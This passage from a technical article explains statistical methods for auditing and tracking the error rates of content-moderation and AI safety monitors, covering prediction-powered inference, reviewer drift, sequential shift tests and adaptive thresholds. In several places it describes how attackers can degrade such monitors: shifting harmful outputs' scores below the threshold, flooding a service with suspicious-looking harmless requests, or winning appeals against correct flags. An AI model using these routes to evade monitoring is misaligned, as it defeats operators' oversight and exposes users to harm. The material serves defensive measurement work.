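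Pinterest can still detect changes if the labeller's errors stay constant. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, it expects to detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% of the usual prevalence in three policy areas. Dobi and colleagues treat such figures as a best case because the calculation assumes that each day's errors are independent. They also find that in many areas, inconsistent labelling and changes in the mix of topics cause more of the daily variation than sampling does. Collecting more labels from the same model doesn't make its labelling more consistent.

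### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced another way to combine the two kinds of labels in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. It doesn't rely on past error rates. The team gives all $N$ items a cheap label $g_i$, draws $n$ of them at random, gives those a careful label $Y_i$ as well, and computes

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-g_i).$$

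The first average comes from the cheap labels, and the second estimates how far off they are. If the cheap labeller becomes stricter, the first average rises and the second falls by the same amount on average, so the estimate stays unbiased. This works because the careful labels come from current traffic.

When harm is common, adding an AI model's labels can greatly reduce the number of posts fact-checkers need to label. Suppose 15% of posts contain misinformation and fact-checkers label 500 posts. Their estimate of the misinformation rate has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. If a model labels a much larger sample and agrees with the fact-checkers on 95% of posts, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 1 point. Without the model, the fact-checkers would have to label about 1,275 posts to get the same precision.

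When harm is rare, the same method can make the estimate less precise. Its precision depends on how often the AI judge and careful reviewers disagree. In the chatbot example, the judge is wrong about 1,001 outputs in a million, mostly false alarms. If reviewers label a random 3,000, prediction-powered inference estimates the number of misses with a standard deviation of about 580, ten times as large as if the team had used only the reviewers' labels. For yes-or-no labels, the basic method helps only if disagreements are rarer than the harm. A refinement, PPI++, multiplies the judge's labels by a factor chosen from the data. Here the best factor is about 0.009, and it reduces the variance by less than 1% compared with using only the reviewers' labels.

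The judge is much more useful for deciding what people should read. Careful reviewers could read all 1,009 outputs that it labels harmful, confirm nine misses, and use the other 1,991 reviews on a random sample of the rest. That would leave only one miss to estimate, with a standard deviation of about 22. This depends on the judge labelling as harmful most of what the monitor missed. If the two tend to miss the same kinds of output and the judge labels only four of the ten misses harmful, the standard deviation rises to 55, hardly better than without the judge.

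### When reviewers change their minds

Even careful reviewers make mistakes, and weighting can magnify them. Suppose they wrongly label one in 1,000 harmless outputs as harmful. In the audit that split 3,000 reviews equally, that would mean 1.5 false finds a day in the low-scoring group. Each counts as 660 misses, so together they would add 990 to an estimate that should be ten. Having two more reviewers check every find would remove most of this error and add little work, because there are so few finds. But it wouldn't reveal harmful outputs that the first reviewer had labeled harmless.

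Meta's figures for nudity show how much labelling can affect prevalence estimates. In the second quarter of 2025, prevalence appeared to rise on Instagram, but Meta attributed this to better measurement and said that views of violating content had not increased. In the third quarter, prevalence rose on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributed largely to reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked. In the fourth quarter, Instagram's figure rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta gave the same explanation.

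The explanation is plausible because a very small change in labelling would be enough. The fourth-quarter rise could come from reviewers labelling one more harmless view in every 3,000 as nudity, or from their recall improving from 60% to about 92%. The new figure would be less accurate than the old one in the first case and more accurate in the second. Meta could separate these effects from a real increase by having the newly trained reviewers relabel an old sample, with experts settling the disagreements. Its quarterly summaries contain no such comparison.

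Reviewers' standards can also shift without any new training. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a long series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them or paid them to be consistent. People also widened their idea of a threatening face as threatening faces became rare, and rejected more research proposals as unethical when clearly unethical ones became rare.

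If moderators behave the same way, they would start counting milder posts as violations when a better filter let fewer violations reach the audit sample. Measured prevalence would then fall less than actual prevalence. The experiments are only suggestive, because moderators have written rules and training, and violations in their samples are far rarer than 6%. A bored reviewer who expects every item to be harmless might instead overlook real violations.

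An AI model that labels each item in a separate request doesn't see the previous items, so it shouldn't drift in this way. This is an advantage for Meta's plan to use AI to measure prevalence. However, a model's labels can change suddenly when its provider updates it or someone edits its instructions. Pinterest uses fixed model versions where possible, records which model and instructions produced each label, and sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. After a change to its policies or instructions, it periodically relabels older samples to keep the figures comparable.

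Meta has published less about its own switch to AI labelling. In its overview of the figures for the first half of 2026, Meta doesn't specify whether AI labelled the samples, so readers can't tell whether a change since 2025 comes from what people saw or from how the samples were labelled. Labelling the same samples by both methods would show whether the labelling method accounts for the change.

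The team can check both human and AI labellers directly with control items, whose labels experts have already settled. Every month, it puts the same control items into the review queue without identifying them. If reviewers label 90 of 300 borderline control items as violating in January and 120 in June, the reviewers must have become stricter, because the items are identical. Borderline items work best because almost everyone will keep labelling the obvious ones correctly.

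The team has to leave control items out of the prevalence estimate, replace some from time to time in case reviewers start to recognise them, and update their settled labels when the rules change. Adding clear violations could also keep harmful content from becoming so rare in the queue that reviewers widen their definition of it. A few hundred control items can't measure a false-positive rate of 0.05%, but they can reveal a change in reviewers' standards before the team mistakes it for a change in what users see.

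## Tests that show when an error rate has changed

A team can use an audit sample to estimate how many errors a monitor made over a day or a quarter. As new figures arrive, the team also has to decide whether a difference from last week is a real change or chance. Some signals need no labels, so software can compute them for all traffic every hour.

### Signals that need no labels

The simplest signal is the flag rate. In the example service, the monitor flags about 1,090 of a million daily outputs, and 90 of those are harmful. Suppose the number of flags doubles to 2,180. If attacks caused the rise and recall is still 90%, there are now about 1,300 harmful outputs a day instead of 100, and precision has risen from 8% to 54%. If harmless outputs caused it, precision has fallen to 4%. The flag rate is the same in both cases, but reviewing 20 random flags would almost certainly show which one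 occurred. About eleven would be harmful if attacks caused the rise, and about one if harmless outputs did.

Interpreting a changed flag rate without labels requires a strong assumption. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) tests for a change in the mix of classes, assuming that the items within each class look the same as before. Under that assumption, if the flag rate doubles, attacks must have become more common. The assumption fails if the harmless outputs change too.

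The distribution of scores contains more information, since it includes outputs far below the threshold. If a software change raises every score by 0.5 in the bell-curve example, a test on just 25 outputs has an 80% chance of detecting it. But if attackers lower the scores of all 100 harmful outputs by two points, which cut recall to 24% in the earlier example, the average score of the million outputs moves by only 0.0002, a fifth of the standard deviation expected from chance alone. Score distributions also change for reasons that don't matter, such as a rise in homework questions at the start of term. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that labels are usually missing at the time of detection, so detectors have to rely on summaries of the inputs.

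A team can also replay known harmful examples through the monitor every day, as it would after a planned update. This reveals changes in the scorer or the threshold, but not new attacks. When Dalvi and colleagues' filter missed every altered email, a replay of the original spam would still have given the usual result.

### How many labels a test needs

Suppose a monitor's precision has long been 50%, and the team wants to notice if it falls to 40%. The team reviews $n$ random flags and raises an alarm if so few are harmful that chance would explain it less than 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, it needs

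$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.842\sqrt{0.4\times0.6}}{0.5-0.4}\right)^2 \approx 152.$$

A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 5% and 0.842 with probability 20%. If the 50% is an estimate from an earlier sample, the team needs about 305 flags from each period.

Detecting a rise in misses takes far more labels. The table uses the same 5% and 80% standards, and the last two rows assume the team samples unflagged outputs at random.

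| Change to detect | Outputs to label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision falls from 50% to 40% | Flagged | about 150 |
| Recall falls from 90% to 45% (misses rise from 10 to 55 per million) | Unflagged | about 78,000 |
| Recall falls from 90% to 80% (misses rise from 10 to 20 per million) | Unflagged | about 900,000 |

One reviewer could label 150 flags in a day or two, but 900,000 outputs is nearly everything the service produces in a day. Sampling by score, as in the audit, helps only if the new misses get high scores.

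### Looking every week

The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to one test. If the team repeats the test every week on new flags and the error rate stays the same all year, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{52}$, or 93%. The team could keep the yearly chance at 5% by allowing about 0.1% per test, but it would have to review about 385 flags a week instead of 150.

Pooling the labels from all weeks makes better use of them, but an ordinary confidence bound is not valid if the team checks it after every new label. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated coin flips and found that a bound meant to be wrong 10% of the time was wrong much more often when they recalculated it as the data came in. Dividing the 10% among all the checks fixed this but made the bound needlessly loose, because successive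 checks share most of their data.

These tests use a lower bound on the error rate that stays valid however often the team checks it. To build one, the team can imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and, before each label, bets that the true error rate is above some value $m$. If the odds are fair for an error rate of $m$ and the true rate is $m$ or less, the gambler's money has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching $40. If it does reach $40, the team can rule out $m$. The lower bound is the smallest value the team hasn't yet ruled out.

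The test compares this bound with the error rate before deployment:

1. The team labels a sample from before deployment and computes an upper bound $U$ on the original error rate.
2. It chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest increase it is willing to ignore.
3. After each new label, it updates the lower bound $L_t$ on the average error rate since deployment.
4. It raises an alarm if $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

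If each bound has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The tolerance makes the test ignore harmless changes. A team could apply the test to the share of reviewed flags that turn out to be false. New topics or languages would then trigger an alarm only if they made precision worse.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. They fed it clean images and images with blur, zigzag lines or a sideways shift. Only the shifted images consistently set off the alarm, though a person would probably find them the easiest to read. With photographs in three densities of fog and a tolerance of five points, only the thickest fog consistently set it off. For comparison, they simulated data streams that changed slowly and ran tests that look for any departure from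 stable data. Those tests behaved much the same whether or not the change made the classifier worse.

The test can be slow to react to a late change because it tracks an average over the whole deployment. Suppose half of all flags are false for 40 weeks, and the share then jumps to 70%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the true average doesn't cross 55% until 14 weeks later, so even perfect labels for every flag would not justify an earlier alarm. One solution is to start a new test every week and keep the old ones running. If each test has a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 100 weeks. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also targets sudden changes, and its expected delay is shorter when the change does more damage. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) builds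 its alarms from bets as well.

### Detecting harmful change with few labels or none

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the new labels with predictions from a second model, which they train to estimate how wrong the main model will be on each item. They then use labelled data from before deployment to choose a cut-off on the predicted error that separates large mistakes from small ones. After deployment, they apply the sequential test to the share of items whose predicted error exceeds the cut-off.

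The second model can be inaccurate as long as it ranks most large errors above small ones. In tests on housing, bicycle, credit and health data, its predictions explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. The method still detected 83% of the harmful shifts that the same test would have found with true labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On census data from different American states and years, Amoukou and colleagues' method found only 48% of harmful shifts, but just 2% of its alarms were false.

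The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that items which wrongly look like large errors don't become more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their data. However, the method isn't guaranteed to detect a harmful shift. A model trained on a monitor's past mistakes may rate a new jailbreak as an easy case that the monitor handled correctly, just as malware detectors made many of their errors with high confidence.

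A few true labels remove the need for this assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add prediction-powered inference to the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. At each step, their method received one item with a true label and fifteen labelled by another model. In one experiment, a small language model answered exam questions that became harder at step 200, and its average error passed the tolerance at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 when the test used only true labels. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, their method raised the alarm at about step 450.

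In an image test, the error passed the tolerance at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only version at about step 800. The label-free method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) raised none. These gains are modest, and the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a system that alerts staff at night. Errors were also common in both tasks, but if misses occurred at a rate of ten in a million, machine labels would add almost nothing to the estimate, as in the audit of the same service.

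### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Adaptive conformal inference changes the threshold after every labelled outcome, without waiting for a test to find a change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed it for prediction intervals, but the same rule can keep a monitor's false-positive rate near a target $\alpha$. The monitor sets its threshold so that a share $\alpha_t$ of recent harmless scores exceeds it. When the next harmless output arrives, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the monitor flags it and 0 if not, and

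$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

The step size $\gamma$ controls how fast the threshold moves. Each false alarm lowers $\alpha_t$, which raises the threshold. Each harmless output that passes raises $\alpha_t$ by a much smaller amount, which lowers the threshold slightly. With a 1% target, one false alarm offsets 99 passes, so the changes balance when 1% of harmless outputs trigger alarms.

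Gibbs and Candès prove that after $T$ outcomes, the share of errors differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma},$$

whatever happens to the data. They tested the method on daily stock prices with $\gamma = 0.005$ and intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes. Fixed intervals failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, but the adaptive ones stayed close to 90%.

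That step size is too large for a strict monitor. With a target of 0.1%, a single false alarm pushes $\alpha_t$ below zero, where the threshold is infinite, and the monitor flags nothing for the next 800 or so harmless outputs. A step a hundred times smaller avoids this, but the guarantee then allows the false-alarm rate to be off by two percentage points even after a million outcomes, which is twenty times the target.

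The rule also controls only the rate it tracks. If harmless scores rise by 0.5 in the bell-curve example and harmful scores stay the same, the threshold rises from 3.09 to 3.59 to keep false positives at 0.1%, and recall falls from 90% to 78%. Attackers could cause this by flooding the service with harmless requests that look suspicious, without falsifying any labels.

### Late, missing and false labels

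Gibbs and Candès assume that the true outcome arrives before the next decision. Reviewers may take days, and by then the monitor has judged millions of outputs. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study a version in which each outcome arrives $\tau$ steps late:

$$\alpha_{t+\tau} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

This amounts to $\tau$ separate interleaved sequences, each updated with only one outcome in every $\tau$, so the guarantee becomes $\tau$ times looser. With a 1% target and the original step size, the largest possible error after a million outcomes is 0.02 percentage points without delay and 20 percentage points with a delay of 1,000 outputs. The typical error can be much smaller.

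Their simulations suggest that a delay matters most when it is long compared with the time that old errors remain informative, though this depends on how the data change. A week's delay may do little harm if traffic drifts over months, but feedback that late is useless against an attack that lasts a day. Long delays can also leave more cases waiting for feedback than a team can track. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses this problem by choosing which cases to track and for how long.

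When harm is rare, a team can control false positives without labeling every output. It can review only the flagged outputs and treat the rest as harmless, an assumption that is wrong for about ten outputs in a million.

The same shortcut fails if the team wants to control misses. The rule would then raise the threshold after each catch and lower it after each miss. If reviewers read only flags, they see every catch and no misses, so the threshold keeps rising until the monitor catches almost nothing.

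Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, avoid this by sending a random share of items for labelling, whatever their scores. The method does not decide those items itself, but their labels show how every possible threshold would have performed. They tested it on a classifier that sorts prompts into one safe category and thirteen kinds of risk. The classifier was right on 79% of plain prompts but only 59% of prompts rewritten to evade it. With labels for about 5% of prompts, the method produced sets of possible categories that were somewhat larger than those from adaptive conformal inference, which used every label.

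The guarantee is too loose for rare harm. With 32 possible thresholds and a million items, the method requests about 10,000 labels and may fall short of its coverage target by 4.7 percentage points. It also assumes that attackers don't react to its decisions. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) allows for attackers who do, but it needs some feedback on every decision.

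False labels can push the threshold in one direction indefinitely. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, show that the damage depends largely on the imbalance between false reports of errors and false reports of success. Even random mistakes cause an imbalance, because most decisions are correct and a random flip usually turns a success into an apparent error. If each report is wrong with probability $p$, the rule balances when the true error rate $e$ satisfies

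$$e(1-p) + (1-e)p = \alpha.$$

If the target error rate is 10% and 5% of reports are wrong, the true error rate settles at 5.6%. For a monitor with a 1% false-positive target, wrong reports on 1% of harmless outputs would drive the true rate towards zero, so the threshold would rise until the monitor flagged almost nothing. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) also finds that random label errors bias the updates. Attackers could do more damage by appealing against correct flags, since each appeal a careless reviewer grants raises the threshold.

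Wang and colleagues' simplest remedy is to ignore reports that can't be true. If the threshold is above the highest possible score, the monitor can't have raised an alarm, so any report of a false alarm must be wrong. Ignoring these reports stops the threshold from rising indefinitely, but only after it has passed every possible score. An operator would do better to set a much lower limit on the threshold and require a person's approval to exceed it.

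### When staff may not read the outputs

Some AI services promise customers that no employee will read their data, which rules out ordinary audits. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested whether a separate model could estimate which of a guard model's decisions are correct. For each of 13 datasets of attacks and harmless text, they trained these estimators on other labelled public data and then applied them to that dataset. The three guard models were right on only 58% to 69% of items on average.

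The best estimators were fairly good at ranking decisions by how likely they were to be correct. A fine-tuned version of the language model Phi-4 distinguished correct decisions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78, depending on the guard. With one guard, the fifth of decisions with the highest estimates were right about 37 percentage points more often than the fifth with the lowest. A service that accepted only the decisions with the highest estimates could keep 38% to 52% of all decisions with an error rate of 15%.

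The estimates were much worse as probabilities. Even the best of the fifteen combinations of guard and estimator had a calibration error of 20.6%, and Faulkner and colleagues warn against reading the scores as the guard's accuracy. In the million-output example, the monitor makes about 1,010 wrong decisions a day. An error of 20 percentage points in its estimated accuracy would equal 200,000 decisions a day, which is too large for any plausible change in the true number to be noticeable.

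Some services also forbid software from reading the text again. For these services, Faulkner and colleagues gave the estimator a noisy string of ones and zeros derived from each input. At an error rate of 10%, this version could accept only 14% of one guard's decisions and under 2% of the other two guards'. A service can still replay known attacks under any privacy promise, but as the researchers point out, this measures performance on the test prompts, not on customers' traffic.

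A service that lets software read its data can use the ranking to send the least trusted decisions to a stronger guard model. The ranking can't show how many attacks get through, because when an attack fools both the guard and the estimator, the guard's decision looks correct. To measure that, the service needs labels from real traffic, which might come from customers who agree to let staff review a random sample. Attackers have strong reasons to refuse, so even these labels would provide little information about them.
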